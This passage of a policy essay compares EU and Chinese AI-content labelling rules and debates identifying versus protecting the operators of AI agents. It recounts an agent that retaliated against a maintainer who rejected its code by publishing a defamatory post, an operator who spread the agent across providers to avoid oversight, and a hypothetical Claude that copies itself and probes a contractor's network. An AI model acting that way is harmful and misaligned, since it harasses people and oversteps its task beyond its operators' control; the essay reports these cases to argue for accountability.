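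Signatories can choose to add more detailed information about where a file came from, but Bontcheva and colleagues encourage them to leave out anything sensitive for privacy or business. If sensitive information is strictly necessary, or a user asks for it, they suggest keeping it in a separate part of the metadata. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that an earlier draft of the code left too much to data protection law. It argued that what counts as personal data in signed metadata is "genuinely contested", so companies would handle it inconsistently.

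A third technique, fingerprinting or logging, is also optional. It requires a registry, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, so that someone could check a suspicious file against a provider's record of what its system made. In principle, a provider could also record who asked for each item, but the Commission wants to keep that sort of information out of marking.

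A mark may still reveal which company's system made the content. A digital signature is only useful if others can check whose it is, and when a provider's detection tool finds the provider's own watermark, it reveals that the content came from that provider's system. Under the code, these tools should be open to users, authorities, researchers and media organisations, among others (Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026)). A journalist might therefore learn that a video came from a particular generator, which could have millions of users.

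The code is voluntary, but the Commission has judged it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories as of 18 November, 103 of which had signed the section on marking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed that section. Midjourney and ByteDance, which both offer image generators, were not on the list. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the law and must show by other means that they comply.

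The law firm DLA Piper warns in *Show your work* (2026) that a mark doesn't show that content is accurate or lawful, and that the lack of one doesn't prove a human made the content, since someone may have removed the mark or the system may have been exempt.

### Deepfakes and public-interest text

Article 50(4) requires deployers of a deepfake to disclose that AI made or altered it, in a way people can see or hear without special tools. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered picture, sound recording or video that resembles an "existing" person, thing, place or event and that someone could wrongly take for genuine. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic person who doesn't exist but plausibly could also counts, though a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. The duty applies even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone. If the deepfake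 is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

This duty doesn't apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The AI Act therefore doesn't require a private citizen who posts a convincing fake of a politician to label it visibly. The company that supplied the generator must still put a machine-readable mark in the file.

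The AI Act doesn't require the platform to look for that mark. A platform that only passes on other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, and the Commission merely encourages it to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. (Very large platforms have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks, and labelling deepfakes is one of the measures they may take.) A private person's deepfake can therefore carry the information that AI made it without any viewer finding out.

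Article 50(4) also covers text that an AI wrote or altered, if someone publishes it to keep people informed about matters of public interest. Examples include a summary of a town council's decision and a storm warning. It does not cover private correspondence. A publisher can omit the AI disclosure if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, and the exemption no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text.

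For published text, the EU accepts real human review and a party who takes editorial responsibility in place of AI disclosure. The European Commission adds that this party's identity and contact details should be public and easy to find. Readers of an exempt article can therefore find out who is responsible for it but may not learn that an AI wrote it. The rest of Article 50 does almost the reverse, requiring disclosure of the AI but not of who is responsible for it.

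### Penalties and dates

A company that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules, while the EU's AI Office supervises systems, including the best-known chatbots, whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the rules can complain.

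Only the marking duty had a grace period. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, while newer systems had to do so from 2 August (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Existing chatbots therefore had to tell people they were AI four months before they had to mark their output. Providers don't have to go back and mark content generated before August.

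### China's labels and metadata

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its labelling measures with three other government bodies in March 2025. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, provides the technical detail. According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), earlier and narrower rules required labels on some AI-made audio and video from January 2020, and on text, images and virtual scenes from January 2023. The 2025 measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can perceive, from implicit labels in a file's metadata.

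In China, services must add explicit labels when their output might confuse or mislead the public. Typical cases include chatbots that simulate people, cloned voices, face swaps and realistic scenes. *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the full standard. Text labels on images must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. Videos must show the label from the opening frame for at least two seconds at normal speed, and a chat interface that carries a label must display it continuously. Audio services can use a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

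Implicit labels are mandatory whether or not the content might mislead anyone. The standard specifies the following fields:

| Metadata field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Label | Whether the content is (1), may be (2) or is suspected to be (3) AI-generated |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the service that generated it |
| ProduceID | Unique number that the generating service gave the content |
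| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributed it |
| PropagateID | Unique number that the platform gave the content |
| ReservedCode1 and ReservedCode2 | Optional security data, such as a digital signature, from the service and the platform |

None of these fields identifies the user. The standard defines "ContentProducer" as the provider of the generation service, not the person who used it to make a video. In a translated article, Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026), the regulator's Yu Yonghe writes that the system can answer the question of "who generated it", which is true only if "who" means a company. If a political consultant uses a popular video app to fake a speech, the fields in the file identify the app but not the consultant.

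The company may appear as a code. A Chinese standards committee adopted rules for these codes in March 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*). The codes identify companies that generate content and are separate from China's identity codes for AI agents.

The content number could help identify the user who requested a file. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* points out that there is no globally recognised system for numbering individual pieces of content, so the number means little to anyone but the service that issued it. A viewer can't identify the user from the number, but an authority can take it to that service, which may be able to look up the account that requested the file.

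Unlike in the EU, platforms in China have to check uploads. The Chinese measures, which appear in English in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), set out three cases. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must add a conspicuous notice saying so. If the metadata has no such label but the user declares that AI made the content, the notice must say that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform finds traces of AI, the notice must describe the content as suspected AI. In each case, the platform also writes its own name or code and a new content number into the file.

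Sources differ on whether platforms must look for those traces. OCPL describes active detection as a duty. Yu writes that the system doesn't make detection mandatory, because many platforms lack the technical means. The wording of the measures supports Yu, since the duty to add a notice arises once a platform has detected something. To limit costs, the metadata records only the latest platform, so it doesn't show the route a video took before that.

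Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously delete or forge a label. But Article 9 of the measures lets users ask a service for content without an explicit label. The service may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling and use, and if it keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. Another translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says these logs include "information on the provided objects". The original Chinese phrase most likely means the people who received the content. If so, the service must keep a record of who asked for content without an explicit label, though only the service holds that record.

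OCPL reads the providers' duties more broadly, as requiring them to log everything they generate. It also notes that the metadata label must stay even when the visible one is removed. Some companies charge for the exemption. ByteDance's Dreamina, an image and video generator, watermarks content for free users but not for paying subscribers.

Use of the labels has grown quickly. According to Geopolitechs' translation, Yu counted more than 150 billion pieces of labelled content from major AI services after four months, and more than 220 million pieces to which major platforms had added notices. But OCPL reports that taking a screenshot, converting a file or exporting it from editing software can remove the metadata. The Chinese rules encourage watermarks, which might survive some of these changes, but don't require them.

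### One video and one phone call

Suppose a political consultancy uses a commercial generator to make a realistic video of a mayor admitting to bribery, and posts it on a large platform under an invented name. In the EU, the generator's provider must put machine-readable marks in the file, and the consultancy, as the deployer, must label the video visibly. The candidate who hired the consultancy isn't a deployer if they only commissioned the video and left all decisions about AI to the consultancy. In China, the generator adds the visible label and the metadata, and the platform adds its own notice and number.

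Suppose an AI agent phones a pensioner to sell roof insulation. In the EU, the provider must design the agent to say at the start of the call that it is an AI. A tone alone isn't enough. The Commission allows providers to leave live, unrecorded output unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible and people know that AI is generating it, so the spoken notice may be the only sign that the caller is an AI.

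China's measures less clearly cover this call, because they apply to online information services. The standard mentions voice assistants and automated customer service, though, and if it applies, the Morse rhythm satisfies it. The service can play the rhythm at the end of a round of conversation instead of the beginning. A pensioner who doesn't know Morse code could hear a compliant label and still think the caller was human.

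The table shows what each party learns from the rules if everyone complies, assuming that China's do cover the call.

| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Video: viewer | AI made it | AI made it |
| Video: platform | AI made it, and probably whose system, if it checks the marks | AI made it, which service, and the content number |
| Video: authority | AI made it, and probably whose system | AI made it, which service, the latest platform, and a content number from each |
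| Call: pensioner | An AI is calling and, under the guidelines, on whose behalf | An AI is speaking, if the pensioner understands the label |
| Call: telephone company | Nothing | Nothing |
| Call: authority | Nothing, unless someone reports the call | Nothing, unless someone reports the call or the service saves it as a labelled file |

Voters would probably most want to know whether a rival candidate paid for the video, but neither set of labels shows that. An authority trying to find the consultancy can ask the platform who holds the account, as it could if a human had made the video. In China, it can also give the content number to the service that generated the video and ask for its logs.

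That second route fails easily. If someone records the video from a screen and reposts it, the new file won't contain the original metadata, so the platform can only label it as suspected AI and give it a new number. A European watermark is more likely to survive the recording, but it would lead the authority at most to the company that supplied the generator.

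## The case for identifying who stands behind an agent

Labels that lead only to an AI's supplier are little help to someone who wants to stop an agent or get compensation from whoever runs it. Scott Shambaugh was in roughly that position in February 2026. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library for the Python programming language. His work includes reviewing code that strangers submit to the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss their work.

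Willison (2026) recounts that an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement for an issue the project had marked as good for beginners. The code looked AI-generated, and a row of crustacean emoji on the account's profile suggested that it ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project wanted such contributions to come from people. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, then researched him and published a 1,100-word blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

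Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had already identified the author as an AI when the post appeared, so he did not fear that it came from an obsessive human who might want to hurt him physically. He could also tell readers this in the rebuttal he drafted that day. But he still didn't know of anyone who could take the post down. The agent later published an apology but left the post online and kept offering code to other projects. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the deployer as unknown.

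The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" (The Decoder, *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*). The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator said that most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long, and that they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was posted. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

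Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. He thinks the answer matters little to everyone else, since personalised harassment is now easy to produce either way. It would matter more to a court, because ordering an attack is a different wrong from leaving an agent unsupervised. The operator had the best evidence on this point, namely the agent's logs and the history of the "soul document" that set its personality and included the instruction "Don't stand down". Identifying the operator would therefore have let Shambaugh question them as well as sue them.

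Within days, AI-written text harmed Shambaugh a second time, when the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and printed quotes from him that an AI tool had made up. This time he knew who the publisher was. Ars retracted the article, its reporter apologised, and more than a thousand commenters knew who was responsible. The comparison with the first incident isn't perfect, since a news site has a reputation to protect and an anonymous hobbyist doesn't, but that difference is part of the case for identification.

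Contact with an operator may be enough to stop an agent, which complicates the case for names. Shambaugh invited the agent's owner to write to him anonymously and prove control of the agent by posting a unique key on one of its accounts. He later asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account soon went quiet, though he never learned who the operator was. Contact alone is not enough to recover damages, however, and in this case it was possible only because the operator chose to write.

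### From an act to a defendant

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a claimant needs a defendant whom a court has power over and an address at which to deliver the papers. Companies must register for this reason. The register gives the name and address of someone authorised to receive legal documents, so claimants don't have to track down the shareholders. Even if the user who sent out an agent is responsible for it, Hadfield argues, the businesses and people who deal with the agent may have no way of finding that user.

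There are partial ways around this. Shambaugh called the agent untraceable, but that may be too strong, since he also found clues to the operator's location, which he withheld to avoid a witch hunt. In the United States, someone can also sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order a platform to hand over its account records. But those records may contain only a throwaway email address, and the plaintiff can't collect damages until the defendant is identified.

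Tracing a harmful act to a defendant means linking the act to an agent and then linking the agent to a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can be sued. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, stress that a legal proceeding needs both links. In the Rathbun case, the first was easy to establish because the code, the comments and the blog post all came through accounts that the agent openly used, but the second was missing.

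In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a case in which the first link breaks. In 2030, someone lets Claude improve their home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's. The logs record a version of Claude that nobody admits to running, and the open-source agents no longer exist. The investigators know who owns the house, but they can't work out which agent approved the connection or whom it was working for.

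The investigators lack what Arbel and colleagues call "thin identity", a tie between every action an AI takes and some human principal. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the checks banks run on customers to detect fraud and money laundering. They expect people to resist it because anyone who runs an agent risks being liable for what it does. Even careful and honest operators therefore have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace. Starting a new copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company. If they are right, voluntary identification will tend to miss the operators whom claimants most need to find.

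Tracing who is responsible for an agent gets harder as agents from different companies work together. Srinivasan (2026) observes that most discussion of liability assumes one developer, one deployer and one user, even though OpenAI and Google already supply tools for building teams of agents from different providers. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require traceability before an accident forces courts to improvise.

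California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, already stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. That would deprive Rathbun's operator of the most obvious defense, but, like Etzioni's similar rule, it doesn't help a claimant find the operator.

According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan tests five areas of liability law: agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. She applies each to situations where one firm builds and deploys the agent, where the developer and deployer are separate but known, and where neither can be identified. In the last situation all five fail, at different points but always because nobody is there to bear the responsibility. Even strict liability, which removes the need to prove fault,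 requires someone to be liable.

### What agent identifiers would add

Agent identifiers mainly supply the first link. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that an identifier could be a watermark on an image or a short header on an agent's request to a website. The identifier would need cryptographic protection to prevent other agents from using it. It could come with a record they call an agent card, which would list the underlying system and its test results, the particular agent's tools and goals, and the people involved, including the user. Only the information about those people supplies the second link.

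Websites' current tools do part of this job. A login token shows a service which account an agent is using, but as Chan and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper, it can't connect an agent's activity across two services, or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses change, and several users can share one. An identifier that worked everywhere could make both connections. In the home internet case, it might have shown that the mystery Claude came from a mapping service rather than the householder's own agent.

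The 2024 proposals work best when a company runs the agent for its user, since that company sees everything the agent does and can attach the identifier itself. Chan and colleagues warned that a user might instead combine systems from several deployers, none of which would seem important enough to monitor, and that a malicious actor could do this to avoid detection. Two years later, Rathbun's operator set up something very similar, whatever the motive. The paper's fallback is to enlist the firms that rent out computing power, which could notice very large deployments, but a single agent that writes code and blog posts is too small to count as one.

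Another approach is to have the people and firms that deal with agents insist on identification. Chan and colleagues expect platforms to lead, partly to protect themselves. They cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating synthetic music and streaming it through fake accounts. Hadfield would legally require any business dealing with an agent to verify the agent's registration, much as employers must check that a new recruit is allowed to work. This should be effective against agents that buy, sell or borrow, because few businesses would deal with an unregistered one. It would have much less effect on an agent that only needs somewhere to publish a blog post.

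### Does only attribution carry legal force?

He and colleagues distinguish four ideas of what makes an agent accountable and argue that only attribution has legal force for acts such as fraud or breach of contract. Their affiliations include a company and Chinese state bodies involved in a national system for attributing agents' actions, so they have an interest in the answer. The last column below applies their scheme to Rathbun.

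| Basis of accountability | How it works | In the Rathbun case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Operators or the public watch what the agent does | The agent's GitHub activity was public, and Shambaugh charted 59 hours of it |
| Reputation | The agent has a lasting public identity and track record | Other projects could refuse the account, but its operator could open a new one |
| Prevention | Limits and approval steps block harm in advance | The operator let the agent publish without review |
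| Attribution | A lawful procedure leads from the act to a definite legal person | Missing |

He and colleagues accept that the first three are valuable but object that none of them gives the injured party a remedy. Shambaugh's data supports this. It showed that the agent had worked day and night from Tuesday evening to Friday morning and had published the attack eight hours in, which is good evidence that software was doing the work. Shambaugh still had no defendant, despite knowing a great deal about the agent's behaviour.

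The claim is nearly true by definition if "legal force" means compensation from the person at fault, but it is overstated if the term covers everything the law can do.

Authorities can act against an agent without finding its operator. Under Hadfield's proposal, an authority could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules, and businesses would then have to stop dealing with it. Rajagopalan's scheme, which borrows from the regulation of aircraft, ships, drones and driverless cars, also includes suspension. Both measures need only a reliable identifier that services check. But the operator might start another agent the next day, so suspension works better if the authority can also find out who keeps starting such agents.

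The law can also hold someone other than the operator responsible. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act places the disclosure duty on an agent's provider. In July 2024, a California court allowed a discrimination case to proceed against Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the court held that the vendor as well as the employer could be directly liable. In cases like this, the responsible party is still a legal person, but not necessarily the operator. Such cases help least with an agent like Rathbun, which a hobbyist put together from OpenClaw and several companies' models, because it would be hard to show that any one supplier was at fault.

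A more radical option is to let people sue the agent itself. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that markets will need this, for the same reasons that the law came to treat corporations as persons. Rajagopalan objects that legal personhood alone would give plaintiffs a name to sue but no representative, no assets and no way to make the agent stop. This objection seems right. Arbel and colleagues try to meet it with an "A-corp", a company run by AIs that holds its own property and signs each act with a digital certificate. But its owners must be identifiable humans, so the proposal keeps the second link.

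Attribution can also succeed without producing a remedy, because the operator may live abroad or have no money. *Agents, Inc*, by Werbach and colleagues, proposes a registration framework for agents and lists available funds among the preconditions for law to work at all, alongside a way to identify the responsible actor. The registered person may also be a front. Werbach and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, since every system of real-name registration has produced one. Tracing an agent would then correctly identify the registered person, but that person would only have rented out their name for a small fee.

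A claimant can also know exactly whom to sue and lose. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over something ChatGPT had written, the court in Georgia concluded that a reasonable user in the circumstances could not have taken the output as stating actual facts. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, suggests that this assumption will become harder to sustain as people rely on AI for everyday and professional decisions. Until then, AI disclosure could work against the victim of a false accusation. The more plainly a post shows that a machine wrote it, the easier it is for the operator to argue that nobody would have believed it. (The argument is weaker for a published attack like Rathbun's than for an answer in a private chat.)

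Arbel and colleagues' deeper worry is that even a solvent, traceable operator often can't foresee what an agent will do. They compare a legal system that can reach only operators to one that, when an employee goes on a murderous rampage, holds the shop liable but not the employee. They therefore also want "thick identity", which means sorting AIs into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can penalise them directly. This depends on the large assumption that AIs will respond fairly rationally to penalties. Either way, their worry is a reason to supplement operator identification rather than drop it.

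Compensation requires a legal person whom a court can reach, and the operator is usually the best candidate. But stopping an agent may require only a reliable identifier or a message that gets through to whoever runs it.

### Rules that already identify someone

Several existing rules require disclosure of who is behind a call, a sale or an advertisement. Some of them apply to AI agents, though lawmakers did not write them with agents in mind.

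| Rule | Who is identified | Who learns it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on artificial or prerecorded voice calls | The person or business responsible for the call | The person who answers | In force; extended to AI-generated voices in February 2024 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 30 | Traders on online marketplaces | The platform; buyers see part of it | In force since February 2024 |
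| EU political advertising regulation | The sponsor, and whoever ultimately controls it | Everyone who sees the advertisement | Has applied in full since October 2025 |
| Proposed US customer checks for cloud computing | Foreign customers of US cloud providers | The provider, and the government on request | Proposed January 2024; not final as of mid-2025 |

The US rule on calls is nearly the reverse of Article 50(1). A caller using an artificial or prerecorded voice must say at the beginning who is responsible for the call, and a business must give its registered name. The message must also include the business's telephone number. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. If the agent selling roof insulation phoned a pensioner in Ohio, it would have to tell the pensioner which firm was calling,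 but this rule would not require it to say that it was an AI. For someone who later wants a refund, the firm's registered name is much more useful than knowing that the caller was an AI, because the name leads to the address that Hadfield's argument depends on.

The EU requires marketplaces to collect a trader's name, contact details, payment account and any trade register number, along with a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent, before the trader can sell to consumers. The platform shows buyers the name, contact details and register number but keeps the identity document and payment account private. If an agent runs a shop that sells faulty phone chargers, the buyer can find the trader without learning that an AI wrote the listing and answered the questions. Small platforms are exempt, and the rule doesn't cover agents that contact people by email.

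The regulation on political advertising requires the information that was missing from the labels on the fake video of the mayor. If a rival candidate paid the consultancy to make and spread the video as part of a campaign, it must carry a label that names the candidate as its sponsor. The candidate is the principal, and the consultancy operates the AI. Naming the principal is probably the right choice for voters. But the consultancy posted the video under an invented name, and someone willing to do that is unlikely to add an honest label. The regulation also excludes political opinions expressed in a personal capacity, so it wouldn't cover an agent that posts a private citizen's own views.

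The US cloud proposal would require companies that rent out computing power to verify who their foreign customers are, keep records, and report certain foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Neither the people an agent contacts nor the public would see this information. In principle, it could help investigators find the operator of the bot that tries passwords on a power company's network, a case no disclosure rule covers. The proposal would miss an operator who runs the bot on a home computer, and it would not require providers to verify American customers. It grew out of a January 2021 executive order on foreign cyberattacks and is not yet binding.

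### China's identity codes and registration plans

China is planning an identification system specifically for agents. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued a policy on the development and use of agents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the authorities are to "explore" registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities, help people find agents and record what each one can do. The platforms would also hold information about developers, deployment methods and compliance certificates. The policy doesn't oblige anyone to register. The list does not mention operators, although "deployment methods" might be broad enough to include them.

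The policy would regulate agents according to risk. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where companies may use agents, and may require filing, testing and product recalls. For agents that do office work or provide entertainment, the government intends to rely mostly on self-assessment and platforms' own rules. A hobbyist's coding agent would presumably fall into the lighter category, though Rathbun was doing that kind of work when it caused harm.

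The technical side is further along. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"* (2026) explains GB/Z 185-2026, a series of national standards on how agents connect to each other, which more than 70 companies helped write. Under the standards, a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, and issues credentials and a unique identity code. The provider can later suspend or revoke the registration. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. This system is close to the agent identifier that Chan and colleagues proposed, with Hadfield's off-switch added. The "GB/Z" prefix marks the series as guidance, so companies don't have to follow it, and the ministry's explanation does not cover who may learn an operator's name from a code.

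The national system that He and colleagues describe, which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, is meant to supply the second link. An operator verifies their identity once and then links each agent to it. The agent can then prove to a website that a verified person or organisation stands behind it without revealing which one. Two state agencies each hold half of the record. Linking an agent is voluntary under present law, and the system does not prohibit unlinked agents, but services that choose to require the credential put pressure on operators to join.

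He and his colleagues acknowledge that tracing can still fail. Sub-agents can share their parent's cryptographic key, in which case tracing identifies the group but not the agent that acted. The system records only interactions that carry a credential or a signature, so harm that an agent does outside those channels has to be traced with ordinary evidence. The injured party also can't look up the operator. Even if Rathbun had been linked to this system and GitHub had required the credential, Shambaugh would have had to persuade the authorities to open a case before anyone found out who was behind the agent.

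## The case for protecting anonymous operators

If China's planned system can lead the authorities to the operator of an agent like Rathbun, it can also lead them to someone whose agent criticises the government. People can have honest reasons to speak anonymously, and some of them now do so through software. American civil-liberties groups made the case for protecting them in 2018, when they opposed a bill that didn't even require operators to give their names.

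### The fight over SB 1001

The bill that became SB 1001 was once much broader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) analyses the March 2018 version, which covered any program that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a human, whatever its purpose. Anyone who used one to mislead people in California would have had to disclose it. Websites and apps with at least 50 million monthly US visitors would have had to let users report suspected bots and, within 72 hours, investigate each report and decide whether to label or remove the account.

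The committee was responding to a trade in fake accounts. It cited a New York Times investigation of Devumi, a company that had an estimated 3.5 million automated accounts and repeatedly sold them as followers. At least 55,000 of the accounts used the names, pictures and other details of real people, including minors.

The committee called the bill "fairly narrow" because it applied only to people who intended to mislead. But Hertzberg then agreed to an amendment that presumed this intent unless the person disclosed the bot. This brought the bill close to a general duty to label bots.

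The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed the bill in letters to the Senate that April and May. It argued that bots often carry a person's own speech, "processed through a computer program". Its examples included a bot that tweeted poetry and another that made fun of people who can't resist arguing, even with bots, a joke that a label would spoil. In the May letter, EFF (2018) added that forcing speakers to include something they would have left out changes their message, which is why US courts look closely at laws that compel speech.

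A label can also make people stop listening. In its April letter, EFF (2018) argued that losing an audience this way could harm a speaker as much as a ban. Lawmakers can't remove this harm without making the label pointless, because a label is useful only if people treat labelled speech differently.

EFF's practical objections were mostly to the 72-hour rule. Platforms would have to guess who was a bot from internet addresses, mouse movements and the timing of keystrokes. They would mislabel some people who hide their location for privacy or dictate their posts because of a disability. Removing an account would satisfy the law, so platforms would have little reason to investigate properly. EFF compared this with US copyright law, under which platforms remove material after a complaint, and said a would-be Senate candidate and Ecuador's president had both abused that system. A platform might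 also demand proof of identity from a human who wanted to challenge a bot label.

The California Legislature amended *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) five times, and the final version met most of these objections.

| Bill in spring 2018 | EFF's objection | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered bots used for any purpose | It would restrict art, satire and political speech | Covers only certain deception about sales and votes |
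| Covered accounts that were automated or designed to mimic a person | It would catch parody accounts run by hand | Covers accounts whose posts are all, or substantially all, automated |
| Large platforms had to act on reports within 72 hours | It would lead to wrongful removals and might unmask people | Platforms have no such duty |

After Governor Brown signed SB 1001, EFF called the result a "crucial victory". It also praised the law for targeting only large platforms, though the prohibition in the final text contains no such limit. *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, makes the same mistake and suggests the law as a template for other states.

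### The right to leave a name off

The main constitutional authority for anonymous political speech is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In April 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, while others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it. A school official who supported the tax complained, and the state elections commission fined McIntyre $100.

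The Court ruled against Ohio by seven votes to two. Because the law restricted political speech, it had to be narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. Ohio argued that names helped voters judge a leaflet, but the Court thought that the name of a private citizen they had never heard of would add little. Ohio also wanted to catch fraud and libel. It already had laws against false campaign statements, however, and the naming rule applied even to leaflets like McIntyre's, which nobody had called false. The Court added that wrongdoers might simply use false names and addresses. (The false David Epstein who wrote to Poldrack would have had no trouble with a rule that merely required a name.)

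The ruling doesn't protect anonymity in every case. The Court accepted that a state's interest in enforcing its laws might justify a more limited identification rule. Justice Ginsburg, concurring, wrote that a state might require speakers to identify themselves in "other, larger circumstances". Justice Scalia dissented, objecting that the Court was striking down a kind of law found in every state except California.

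How far *McIntyre* protects the operator of an AI agent probably depends on how much of the speech is the operator's own. The Court considered Ohio's rule especially intrusive because a signed leaflet "reveals unmistakably the content of her thoughts". Someone who writes political opinions and has an agent post them is in much the same position as McIntyre. Rathbun's operator said they had not ordered the attack on Shambaugh or read it before the agent posted it. If so, their name on the post would have revealed who ran the agent but very little about what they believed. It would be awkward for them to claim the post as their own speech to stay anonymous and then disown it to avoid liability.

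### How enforcing a label can expose a name

Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, explain how a law that requires only a label can threaten anonymous speakers. They imagine a Twitter account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician. The politician suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor under a law that requires election bots to disclose that they are bots. The prosecutor can investigate only by finding whoever is behind the account. The platform has to name the operator if the account is a bot, and if a person wrote the posts, that person has to come forward and prove it. No official procedure lets people prove they are human without revealing who they are.

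A bot disclosure law could unmask a critic who has never used a bot. In 2019, Lamo and Calo thought that people could often avoid this by showing they were human in conversation, which chatbots of the time did badly. They expected the problem to grow as bots improved, and it has, because a fluent conversation no longer shows that someone is human.

The risk is smaller if the law puts the duty on the company that supplies the AI, as Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act does. This works less well for an agent a hobbyist built at home, because the provider and operator may be the same person.

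Lamo and Calo had two further objections to general labelling laws. Political bots do much of their harm through their numbers, by making a candidate look popular or flooding a discussion with nonsense, and labelled bots can still do this. Labels also make it easy to block all bot speech, including in countries where the government wants to silence its critics. The Knight essay adds that many social media platforms ban bot accounts, so a mandatory label could get an account removed.

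### A label costs a speaker less than a name

The objection to disclosing an operator's name is much stronger than the objection to labeling an AI. A label may weaken a message or ruin a joke, but a name can expose the operator to an employer, a violent former partner or the police, and the operator can't take it back. The Knight essay mentions journalists, transgender people and survivors of domestic violence among those who rely on pseudonyms for safety.

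After SB 1001 passed, EFF acknowledged that labelling an account as a bot doesn't in itself reveal who runs it. During the debate over the bill, EFF had said that it didn't oppose bot labels as such, and that a targeted rule might be justified for bots that try to sway an election, especially at scale. It wanted lawmakers to explain in each case why it mattered that a bot was speaking instead of a human. It didn't think mistaking a bot for a person was harmful enough to justify a legal duty. Dennett would have disagreed. Lawmakers can meet most of EFF's objection by drafting the law more narrowly and exempting art and satire.

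The two demands can easily merge, as they did in another Californian bill from 2018, AB 1950. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, it would have required social media sites to label automated accounts and link each one to a natural person. The bill would therefore have explicitly required the kind of identification that EFF feared as a side effect of SB 1001.

Arguments against broad labels still persuade some politicians. In November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI services warn users that their output might be inaccurate. She objected that it would also apply to artistic work that wasn't meant to be factual (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). An accuracy warning is a different kind of label, but EFF had made much the same point about SB 1001 and bots that write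 poetry.

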